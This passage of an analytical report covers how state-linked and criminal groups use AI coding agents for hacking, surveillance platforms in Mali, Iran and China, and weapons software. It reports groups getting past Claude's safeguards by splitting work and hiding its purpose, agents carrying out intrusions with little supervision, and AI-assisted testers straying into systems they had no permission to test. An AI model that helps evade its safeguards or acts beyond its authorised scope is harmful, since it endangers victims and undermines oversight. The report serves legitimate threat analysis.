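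AI seems to have played a much smaller role in these cases than Claude did in GTG-20006. But OpenAI noted in February 2026 that some actors use several models. A user who asks ChatGPT to fix a script may therefore be running an agent on another model.

### Google's reports from autumn 2026

By September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thought it safe to assume that every threat actor was using AI somehow and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. Google's evidence about state-linked groups' use of AI agents was more modest. The news site CyberInsider's summary of Google's report that month described a China-linked espionage group that had tried, but not yet managed, to build an agent for studying targets and scanning their systems.

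In the most striking agent case in Google's report, a financially motivated criminal took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials. Google also said it had not seen anyone run a fully autonomous system that found zero-days and used them against real targets. Two days later, Anthropic published its account of GTG-10007, a group that came close to running such a system, since its agents found flaws and wrote exploits. But the tests Anthropic described took place in the group's own lab, and the attempts against foreign governments' devices were part of a separate workflow.

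In November, Google announced what its analysts believed was the first cyberattack run by AI with no person involved at any stage. The system turned newly released security fixes into attacks on the flaws they repaired. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, noted that Google named no group or state and based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code. The data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Many criminals speak Russian, and these websites are not obvious targets for a spy service, so the case should not be counted as state-linked without more evidence.

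The same Google report did mention a China-linked group that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. This could be the group whose attempts Google had described in September, or another with the same idea. Building a framework does not show that it works against a defended network.

### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Most public information about these cases comes from companies describing how their own models were used. Martin pointed out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for how much misuse it detects, so readers cannot tell whether GTG-20006 is one of a few such groups or one of hundreds. Outside investigators can check part of the companies' accounts by examining the emails and malware that reach victims.

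In October 2025, the security company Volexity concluded that a China-aligned group it calls UTA0388 was using language models, partly because its phishing emails mixed languages and contained details that made no sense. The Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned that month overlapped with the same group. This is one of the better-supported cases because Volexity examined what the hackers sent and OpenAI examined their prompts, although the help OpenAI described was modest.

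Investigators have also found malware that calls a language model while it is running. Ukraine's computer emergency response team described one such program in July 2025 and attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. The program sent its requests to an open-weight model through a public hosting service. Google Threat Intelligence Group called it PROMPTSTEAL in a November 2025 report on the first malware it had seen using AI in this way. This is good evidence that state hackers use models in their operations, but malware that calls a model is different from malware written with a coding agent.

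Suspected Russia-linked hackers used two other programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations, and both show signs of AI-written code. Each contains a lot of useless code that appears to be camouflage. In CANFAIL, comments explained that whole blocks were unused. A person hiding malware has no reason to write such notes, but a model might well add them when asked for filler. LONGSTREAM repeated one irrelevant check 32 times. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* concluded from these signs that a language model had generated the filler. Google is itself an AI company, but it based this finding on the malware rather than on Gemini's records.

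There is some evidence that attackers also use agents in live intrusions. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers using an open-source agent framework called Cairn to breach organisations autonomously. Otto reported that Google saw Cairn and a similar framework, PentAGI, in activity aimed at a US aerospace organisation and at organisations across Asia. The choice of targets can't establish a state link, because industrial spies and people who sell stolen data are interested in targets like these, as well as intelligence services.

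Malware analysts can sometimes tell that a model probably wrote a piece of code, but the code rarely shows which tool the hacker used, what they asked for or how long a person spent correcting it. Analysts will also miss AI-written code that looks like a person wrote it. The outside evidence therefore supports the general claim that state-linked hackers use AI to write software, but reveals much less about the division of labour that Anthropic described.

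### How much the agents did alone

The table lists the main cases from the least to the most work done without a person. The order is approximate because the companies measured different things and none published a full log.

| Case | What ran without a person | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| APT41 and APT42, using Gemini | Nothing reported | Asked for code and explanations, then ran the operations |
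| APT45, using Gemini | Large batches of prompts about known flaws | Not reported, but probably chose how to use the results |
| GTG-30004 | Research on people from an existing list | Supplied the list and built the system with Claude's help |
| GTG-20006 | Malware upkeep, renewal of stolen access, copying of cloud files | Chose each target and revised the skills |
| GTG-1002 | Attack steps, for hours at a time | Chose targets and approved the main stages |
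| GTG-10007 | Scheduled collection, reconnaissance and long stretches of exploit research | Built the systems, read the output and took part in intrusions |

GTG-10007 comes last in the table because its collection and research could run with nobody present. If the table ranked only break-ins, GTG-1002 would probably come last, since GTG-10007's operators took part directly once they had a way into a network. Autonomy varies by task within an operation, so calling a whole campaign "autonomous" can be misleading.

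People tended to delegate tasks most fully when mistakes would have minor consequences. An agent that downloads the wrong public document wastes a few seconds, and one that writes a faulty exploit in a lab can try again. An error inside a victim's network might expose the whole operation, which may be why people supervised that work more closely.

Anthropic ranked two criminal cases and a lone hacktivist above state hackers for how autonomously they used AI. Their agents carried out reconnaissance, break-ins and theft against several victims for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic put GTG-20006 one level lower, except for the scheduled jobs. One explanation is that a criminal who attacks hundreds of companies can carry on if some of them notice, while a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for months has to stay hidden. The fully automated attack that Google described fits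 this explanation. Otto reported that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to notice.

Operations that gave the AI more autonomy did not always do more harm. Anthropic noted that several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

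## What surveillance and weapons software have state-linked users built with coding tools?

Anthropic found people using Claude to work on surveillance and military software, mostly without attacking anyone's network. A government can learn about people without breaking into a network, by ordering phone companies to hand over records or having officials read social media, but it then needs software to collect and sort the material. Armed forces also need software, including programs that aim and steer weapons. Almost all the public information about these cases comes from Anthropic, since press coverage relies on its September 2026 report and interviews with its staff.

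### Mali's phone surveillance platform

The largest of these systems was Lakana 360, which a single Claude subscriber built for Mali's state intelligence service, ANSE. Anthropic judged that the subscriber, GTG-50027, was probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako. Mali has a military government, and Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented its security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and members of civil society.

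The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's mobile networks, which have roughly 25 million SIM cards between them. It can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, guess at secret meetings and check a phone user against the national biometric register. ANSE staff can also request an AI-written dossier on any phone number.

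The consultant relied on Claude for most of the engineering, but Anthropic's account is less clear about which model writes the dossiers. Anthropic says at one point that the consultant directed Claude to generate them, but elsewhere that Claude designed the software and did not analyse the dossiers, and that the platform runs on local models. Most likely, Claude helped build the dossier component and another model writes the dossiers.

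Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, and Anthropic said the consultant designed the platform to get round this requirement. It said the dossier component's warrant requirement was removed on request. The new design labelled the component a national pipeline, turned the legal check off by default and let the service keep the data indefinitely. Such a change can be as small as a different default setting in the code. Programmers often change defaults, so a reviewer who saw only that edit might miss its effect on anyone with a Malian phone number.

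ANSE has deployed the platform on its own computers, where it runs without Claude. Anthropic did not explain how it knew this or say how many people ANSE has investigated with the platform. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) and Anthropic's own report both describe a system that "monitored" 25 million SIM cards. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026) uses the more careful phrase "capable of monitoring". The figure is the number of phones the platform can reach, and an intelligence service would probably examine only a small fraction of them closely.

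### Iran's shared case files

GTG-34007 consisted of two linked units in Iran that used 16 Claude accounts between them. Anthropic had high confidence that both had ties to the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. It found evidence that they responded to orders from senior officials and vetted candidates for government posts. The evidence of who the work was for is therefore stronger than in most of the other surveillance and weapons cases.

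Both units sent what they collected to Arman, a case-management system that the government probably controls. A person's file listed their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". Provincial units sent data to the central system, and each could build its own tools to do so.

One unit belonged to an organisation that had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit gave Claude the source code for Arman and had it build a new web interface for the system. Any company with an old internal database might request the same work. The unit also used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that identified 39 accounts belonging to opposition figures and Iranians abroad.

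The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that posed as a tool for looking up prayer times and collected the identities of social media users. Claude also helped build software for linking phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people, a phishing page for national ID details, and a bot for reporting Telegram accounts in bulk. The unit finished the extension and put it to use, and Anthropic said other operators used the tools to profile Iranians.

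Some of these tools are close to hacking. A phishing page, for example, works by deceiving its victims. Anthropic did not say clearly whether people installed the extension without knowing what it did or whether the unit ran it to copy information from social networks. The extension's disguise suggests that it was meant for other people to install. The web interface for Arman involved no such deception. Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of the software.

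The two units shared no code or staff, yet both asked Claude to fix the same technical problems with Arman. Anthropic took this as a sign that AI was helping the security services overcome technical and bureaucratic obstacles. It could also mean that Arman was bad software and that staff in both places used a popular coding tool to fix it.

GTG-30005 helped design a surveillance platform for the Iranian state. The platform combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Anthropic did not name the agency behind it or say whether it was in use.

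### Daily monitoring by Chinese police

One user, which Anthropic said it believed was a municipal cyber police unit in China, used Claude for routine office work. Anthropic did not give a confidence level for this attribution. It grouped the user with two others as GTG-14021. All three worked on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

The police unit gave Claude Code custom skills for a daily task. The agent extracted posts through an automated web browser, queried a government surveillance database, wrote a report on politically sensitive incidents and sent it to supervisors. One account it followed was "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher", which shares protest footage and censored news from inside China. The police developed the software for themselves, and the daily reports were already in use. A monitoring dashboard they tried to build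 with Claude had reached a live test.

Another user in the group, a local state security bureau, produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights organisations abroad. It then wrote a manual so that colleagues could repeat the process. The manual included a prompt for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. GTG-14022, the probable government contractor that compiled briefings on dissidents, automated its work further, running its document production in Claude's code execution environment and processing 15 to 30 or more news articles a day with little human involvement.

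These systems needed Claude to run, whereas the Malian platform needed it only during development. They also did work that governments were already doing. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that governments were "automating parts of the job" and had not fundamentally changed whom they targeted.

### A surveillance product for sale

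Governments can also buy surveillance software ready-made. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account being used to build a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account, GTG-54009, to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools.

The platform sorted people by location, social group and political leaning, and wrote briefings in formal Arabic in the style of government reports. Claude helped build it and did some of the classification, about 25 posts at a time. The style suggests S2T had Gulf governments in mind, but Anthropic did not identify a buyer, so the link to a state is unproven. The project was still a pilot at the time of the ban.

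This is the one surveillance case with substantial support from outside Anthropic. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a brochure found among leaked Colombian military files to describe a similar S2T product. The brochure is evidence of what the company offered customers, but it doesn't show what this account later did.

### Rocket guidance in Yemen

Anthropic first reported on conventional weapons in September 2026. In the four cases that involved developing weapons or the software to aim them, the users already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware, and they used Claude mainly for software.

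GTG-87001, a group in northern Yemen, was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles. One missile in that family was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres on its way to a target at more than five times the speed of sound. The group used Claude Code in place of human engineers to develop software for steering and stabilising the weapons. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. They also split the work over many sessions and hid its purpose. Claude's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

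The group test-launched the rocket and within hours was asking Claude why it had failed. Anthropic concluded from these questions that the test had apparently failed. They are good evidence that something went wrong, but they do not show whether Claude's code was to blame. Anthropic had only a limited view of the wider programme and no evidence that the group had put a working weapon into service. It did not report a test of either of the longer-range designs, so the 2,000-kilometre range is a goal and only weak evidence of what the group could build.

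It is uncertain who the group worked for. Harisi (2026), in *Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software to design and build guided weapons*, attributed the project to rebels. Shalev (2026), in *Houthis Used AI To Build Weapons. CEO*, named the Houthis, the armed movement that controls most of northern Yemen, but noted that Anthropic never used that name. The Associated Press was more cautious, referring to users in "Houthi-held Yemen".

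A Houthi connection is plausible because the Houthis govern the area and have a missile force, and a private group would have little use for a missile with that range. But this is an inference from the location and type of weapon, and Anthropic did not link the group to any authority. Even a proven link would be to a movement that most countries do not recognise as Yemen's government.

### Chinese and Russian weapons projects

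GTG-17001 was working on a Chinese system to protect vessels from torpedoes. The user had Claude draft a specification for the fire control system, the part that aims the defensive weapon and decides when to use it. The user wanted a Chinese defence manufacturer to approve the specification so that the project could move on to certification and testing.

Most of Claude's work in this case was paperwork. It produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, a slide deck for executives and a comparison with US systems based on public information. The user had Claude criticise each draft of the proposal as a hostile expert, then revised it. Claude also wrote parts of the fire control software and a plan for testing them. Anthropic did not report that the manufacturer had approved the specification or that anyone had built the system.

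The user claimed to work for an equipment maker in the US defence sector, but Anthropic assessed that they had ties to a Chinese defence manufacturer and that the Chinese navy was the intended customer. Anthropic could not attribute the work to a specific company or person, so the link to the state is a judgement about the project's purpose.

The evidence is stronger for GTG-17002. Account data and the content of flagged conversations linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The user built software for planning how to jam an opponent's radar and disable its air defences. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic considered the user a defence researcher but did not report that the armed forces had adopted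 the software.

The Russian drone team GTG-27005 tested its software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto circuit boards. The team designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, eight of which had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic thought the team's members had ties to a regional university, but any state role remains unproven.

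### Building for a state and breaking in

When a hacker breaks into a network, the owner may notice and call in investigators, and a provider that sees an agent carrying out the attack can warn the owner, as Anthropic did during the GTG-1002 campaign. When a government commissions software to use on its own records, there may be nobody outside the project to report it. Anthropic did not say whether Mali's mobile operators had agreed to cooperate with Lakana 360, but their customers would have had little chance of finding out if they had.

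The provider can see a break-in as it happens when an agent runs commands inside a victim's network, but when an agent builds a database for a security service, the provider may see only the software being built, because the arrests or interrogations come later. The Chinese police reports were an exception because Claude helped produce them every day.

Much of this work looks like commercial software development. Phone companies analyse call records to detect fraud, insurers keep case files, and marketing firms monitor what people post about their clients. Weapons projects also overlap with civilian engineering, since survey drones need flight-control software. Customers in all these trades ask for new features and complain about bugs, so long projects with many revisions are normal. Details such as a field for recording someone's religious or political beliefs can still suggest the software's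 purpose, but they may appear in only a few of hundreds of requests.

The work can also be legal in the client's country. Governments can authorise their police to monitor people, and they routinely buy weapons for their armed forces. A Chinese manufacturer designing torpedo defences for China's navy would presumably be acting within Chinese law. But a government contract does not prove that the work is lawful. The consultant in the Malian case was working for a state agency but designed the platform to avoid a requirement of Malian law.

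Providers do not have to settle that question before they ban a user. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits surveillance and profiling without consent, uses that violate civil liberties or human rights, and the design or development of weapons. These rules concern the software's purpose. Anthropic also bars use from some countries, whatever the purpose. It banned GTG-17001 and the accounts in GTG-34007 partly on those grounds.

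A provider may also refuse work that its own government considers lawful, as a dispute in the United States shows. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it supported all lawful national security uses of Claude except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American reported that the Pentagon wanted AI for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk.

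ACLU and CDT (2026), two US civil liberties organisations, argued in a court brief that existing law did not adequately protect people in the United States from AI surveillance, and that Anthropic's limits were therefore critical. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) that AI companies were in the uncomfortable position of making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

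Anthropic's position in that dispute also implies that it would accept some military work for the US government that it would ban for users in China or Yemen. To enforce such rules, a provider has to know who the customer is as well as what the software does.

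## How much do coding tools help state-linked operations?

Uplift is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. A group can use AI for most of its work and still get little uplift if its members could have done the work almost as well with their old tools. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more damage the actor did with AI, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly a group finishes a task, and scale is how many targets or how much stolen data it can handle at once. Anthropic doesn't define depth closely, but it seems to cover harder work and specialist knowledge that the group would otherwise lack.

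Measuring how much a coding tool helps an attacker requires comparing the same actor, or closely matched actors, doing the same task with and without the tool. Researchers can't run that experiment on a Russian espionage group. A provider sees only what the group did with AI and has to guess what it could have done without it. Anthropic's Jacob Klein, for example, estimated that the 2025 campaign run through Claude Code would have taken about ten people without AI.

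The answer also depends on whether the comparison is with having no access to one product or no access to any AI tool. A hacker who loses access to Claude can switch to another model, so any one product helps less than AI as a whole.

### Controlled trials

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 volunteers attempted three simulated attacks, half of them using AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

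On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the first few questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and encouraged them to keep going. Refusals also held people back. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse to answer at least once.

These results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. The volunteers had been given chatbots and eight hours. RAND did not recruit new volunteers for the second test, so it did not measure uplift directly. But if almost no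 novice could finish the harder attacks in 2025, and a novice who can install Claude Code could finish them in 2026, the uplift on those tasks must be large.

The challenges had no defenders watching for intruders, and Sperisen and colleagues thought future tests would need them. AISI's simulated networks also lack active defenders and have no penalty for setting off an alert. A spy who has to stay hidden for months would probably gain less than these tests suggest.

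*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese study, tested people with more experience of this work. Its participants were 40 penetration testers, who attack networks with permission to find their flaws. The researchers paired them mainly by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours on identical copies of a network and earned points for each security problem they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones.

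The testers with AI scored 65.95 on average, against 26.75 for those without, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. They also got further, with about 65 percent demonstrating a problem on the internal network, compared with 15 percent of the unaided testers. When the agent then attempted the task alone, it scored 76, above the average for either group, but never got into the internal network. At least in this test, the agent needed a person to direct it to get that far.

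AI raised the average score a great deal, but the highest score, 158, came from a tester working without it. The best score with AI was 135. This matters for governments that already employ very good hackers.

Yu and colleagues also found that 15 of the 20 testers with AI strayed into systems they had no permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without AI. Straying could also be a problem for spies, who have no permission anyway, because an agent that enters systems its operator did not choose could alert the victim.

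### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The broadest evidence on real attackers is the study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had caught each account, and the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify, so the sample was not random. They summarized what each user did, then matched the summaries to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques. This gave them 13,873 observed actions covering 482 techniques.

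Most of the users wanted help with preparation, and 560 accounts, or about 67.3 percent, used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement inside a victim's network. The difference matters for uplift because a competent programmer could write much of the malware by hand, only more slowly. Moving through an unfamiliar network takes experience and quick decisions, so help with it may let a beginner do something they otherwise couldn't.

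The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of components for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added these components instead of multiplying them so that one missing component would not reduce the total to zero. A user who built working malware could therefore score highly even if nobody knew of a victim.

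The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues took this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. The scores are weak evidence of this because they include no comparison with what the same people could do without Claude. A skilled group with an important target could score highly even if the model had saved it only a few hours. The researchers described the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise.

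The techniques changed much less than the ratings, which jumped 23 points. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. The use of AI for account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist inside a network) rose by 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. Both changes are consistent with attackers using AI more after they break in. Anthropic could make the rise in ratings easier to interpret by publishing the three components of the score separately for each half of the year.

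The study also groups criminals, hobbyists and spies together, with no separate results for state-linked users. It uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so a group with several accounts may count more than once. Its 6.5 percent figure for lateral movement therefore does not measure the share of state hackers who use AI for that purpose.

### Why GTG-1002 scored the maximum

GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage group, scored 100 and used 30 techniques. That number of techniques is above the median, but dozens of accounts rated medium used a similar number, and several low-risk accounts used more.

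A count of ATT&CK techniques measures how varied a user's activity was, not how much of the work the model did. Someone who asks Claude to write scripts for 30 techniques gets the same count as someone whose agents carry out all 30 against a foreign ministry. ATT&CK had no entry for the way GTG-1002's framework coordinated its agents, so the count barely reflected the campaign's most important feature.

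Guru and colleagues attributed the maximum score mainly to this coordination. That is plausible, but the score also rises with impact, and GTG-1002 had broken into government agencies. The researchers checked whether the hackers' own technical skill explained the results, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order when they removed it. They did not report a similar check for impact. The score is therefore better evidence of how serious the campaign was than of how much Claude added to it.

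### Old playbooks and industrial scale

AI providers seem to disagree overall about how much AI helps threat actors. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining novel offensive capability from its models. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing "industrial-scale" use, and in September Anthropic reported that AI had executed or orchestrated most of the operations in its cases.

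The companies largely agree about the attacks themselves. Anthropic also described familiar attacks that take less effort with AI, and Google reported in May that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting. The companies disagree about how much of the work AI now does.

Better models explain some of it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It measured length by how long a human expert would take. Models released after the estimate exceeded the trend. A judgement from October 2025 was therefore about much weaker tools.

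But the dates can't be the whole explanation, because GTG-1002 was already running its campaign in September 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI published its report. The companies also studied different users. OpenAI's cases mostly involved people asking ChatGPT for help, while 80 percent of the accounts in Anthropic's study had misused Claude Code. Anthropic's 2026 cases were chosen for being notable, so they are a poor guide to the average hacker.

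OpenAI may also have missed the more automated part of some operations, because some hackers use several models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine a phishing system they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told reporters that this practice left investigators with "just a glimpse" of how an actor used any one model.

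"Novel capability" can also mean a technique that is new to the world or one that is new only to the person using it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported with high confidence that criminals had used AI to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Bypassing a login check is an old kind of attack, but these criminals might not have found this flaw on their own. The same could be true of the students in GTG-10007, whose agents found unknown flaws in a security product. AI can therefore give a group a lot of uplift even if every attack uses a known technique.

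### Has AI closed the gap between states and individuals?

Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals, and argued that the main difference between state and criminal hackers was now intent, not sophistication. CyberScoop reported this as AI having removed state hackers' skill advantage. The headline of Townsend (2026), *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, attributes a similar view to Google.

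The evidence that coding tools help is strongest on the scale of operations. In one of Anthropic's cases, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone, GTG-50029, broke into at least 14 of 42 target organisations. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A few years ago, most people would have assumed a team was behind either operation.

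The account study, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), also offers some support. It reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. We would expect a larger difference if skill still determined what a hacker could attempt. But Anthropic had no comparable figures from before these users had AI, and users may not have succeeded with every technique they asked for help with.

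The individual cases also don't show how much AI helped each person. Anthropic did not establish what the hacktivist could have done without AI, and readers don't know how many others tried the same thing with the same tools and failed. The trials are somewhat more informative. In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical users, as one would expect if AI were closing a skill gap, although the difference could have been due to chance. In the Chinese study, an unaided tester beat everyone else, which suggests that expertise still matters.

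States also have advantages that depend little on hacking skill. They can order phone companies to hand over records, protect their hackers from prosecution at home, and employ analysts to use what the hackers steal. The surveillance platform in Mali depended on access to the country's mobile networks, which a lone programmer with Claude would not have had. The evidence supports the claim that AI has narrowed the gap in labour and tools, but not that an individual can now do whatever an intelligence service can.

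Skilled states can do more with coding tools even if their lead over other attackers narrows. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that automating research frees people for the strategic parts of a campaign. Automation also makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that were once too minor to justify the effort. If agents get further with a person directing them, as they did in the Chinese study, an experienced hacker may become more valuable, because one person can direct several operations. The speed at which people can check the agents' work may then be the limit, since Claude often reported false findings in the 2025 campaign.

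Coding tools may deepen capabilities most for governments with few specialists. One consultant built most of the Malian platform, and the weapons group in Yemen used Claude in place of engineers. Martin reported that David Agranovich, a former US National Security Council official who now works at Google, compared AI with the commercial spyware industry because both give state-grade capabilities to actors who could never have built them. The comparison fits these governments well, since many spyware customers are states that lack the skills to make their own.

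### Detected accounts and missing totals

All the providers' figures come from users they caught. A criminal who asks for ransomware is easier to notice than a government programmer who asks for a database, so the figures probably underrepresent careful state-linked users. The 832-account study is narrower still, covering only accounts that Anthropic banned for breaking its rules on hacking. It therefore probably misses most surveillance and weapons projects, where coding tools may have helped governments at least as much as they have with hacking.

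Companies prefer to write about striking cases, so published cases overstate how much AI helps a typical hacker. But the most capable groups may also be the best at avoiding detection, in which case the public record understates what AI can do for them.

The reports do not give totals for state-linked misuse. Anthropic described the 832 accounts as a subset of those it had banned for malicious hacking and did not give the full number. OpenAI's count of disrupted networks includes scams and propaganda as well as hacking. To tell whether state-linked misuse is growing, outsiders would need the number of state-linked users found in each period, the number of people using the service, and some account of how detection had changed. Without these, a rise in reported cases could mean that more state-linked users are misusing AI or that investigators are finding a larger share of them.

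Even complete figures from every provider would leave out people who run models on their own computers. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state that accepted that delay could get much of the same help without an account that a provider could ban.

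## Can providers keep state-linked users out?

Unlike open-weight models, Claude and ChatGPT require an account, which the provider can refuse to open for a state-linked user. Providers screen customers by country, company ownership, payment details and identity, and they limit what some new customers can do. These controls act before the user types a request, so they work the same way whether the user plans a jailbreak or an ordinary programming job. They keep out some users and slow down others. But most establish only who opened the account, and a government hacker may have a valid passport and a registered employer, or use an account that someone else opened.

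### Country and ownership rules

Anthropic does not support the use of Claude in China, Russia or Iran. RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, and that some people there reached American chatbots through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be connecting from somewhere else. A provider usually judges location from the network address, phone number and payment details, which may not match where the person actually is.

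Country bans block ordinary users along with state-linked ones. A ban on Iran cuts off the security services, but also students and the dissidents those services watch. An intelligence agency can probably get around the ban more easily than a student or dissident can. Country bans also miss anyone who works for a foreign government from a permitted country.

Companies in unsupported regions also got around the restrictions by using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through ownership, including any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence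 services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.

The ownership rule therefore excludes companies for what a government could demand of them, not for what they have done. A Chinese-owned accounting firm in Singapore loses access to Claude even if no official has ever contacted it. The rule works only if the provider can find out who owns a customer. Anthropic later discovered that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had used a shell company to run a service selling access to American models, and the shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax. A freelancer, like the consultant who built Mali's phone surveillance platform, may have no parent company to check.

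### Payment, phone and identity checks

Payment and phone checks give providers little evidence of who a user is. A successful payment shows that the card works, and a texted code shows that the user can receive messages at that number. The account networks that Anthropic uncovered used stolen or virtual cards and disposable email addresses. Most customers barely notice payment and phone checks, but the checks shut out people without an accepted card or phone number.

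Identity documents are stronger evidence. In 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for them through Persona Identities, a verification company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, digital IDs, employee badges and temporary paper documents. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

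Anthropic asks some users for ID, either for certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. It can also demand ID when an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the ID check.

An identity check can confirm that a person matches a document, but not who pays them, what they plan to build or whether a colleague will use the account. A foreign passport might prompt a closer look, but many Chinese, Russian and Iranian citizens live abroad and have no ties to their governments.

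Identity checks are more useful for keeping banned users from returning, because another passport is much harder to get than another email account. In 2025, OpenAI applied this idea to organisations whose software uses its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reported that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

Providers can also restrict what new customers can use. OpenAI requires separate approval, or sufficient usage or budget limits, for some models and features. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. The aim was to stop people from extracting that reasoning to copy the model, so the restriction has little bearing on espionage. It may still inconvenience honest developers who edit earlier messages, for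 example to shorten a conversation. Limits on new accounts mainly give the provider time to observe a customer, since it can learn almost nothing about the customer's intentions from the account's age.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Tiered access means offering most people a model with strong safeguards and giving vetted users a less restricted one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model. Fable is widely available, with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for users Anthropic has vetted. In some fields, the safeguards seem to have little effect on ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

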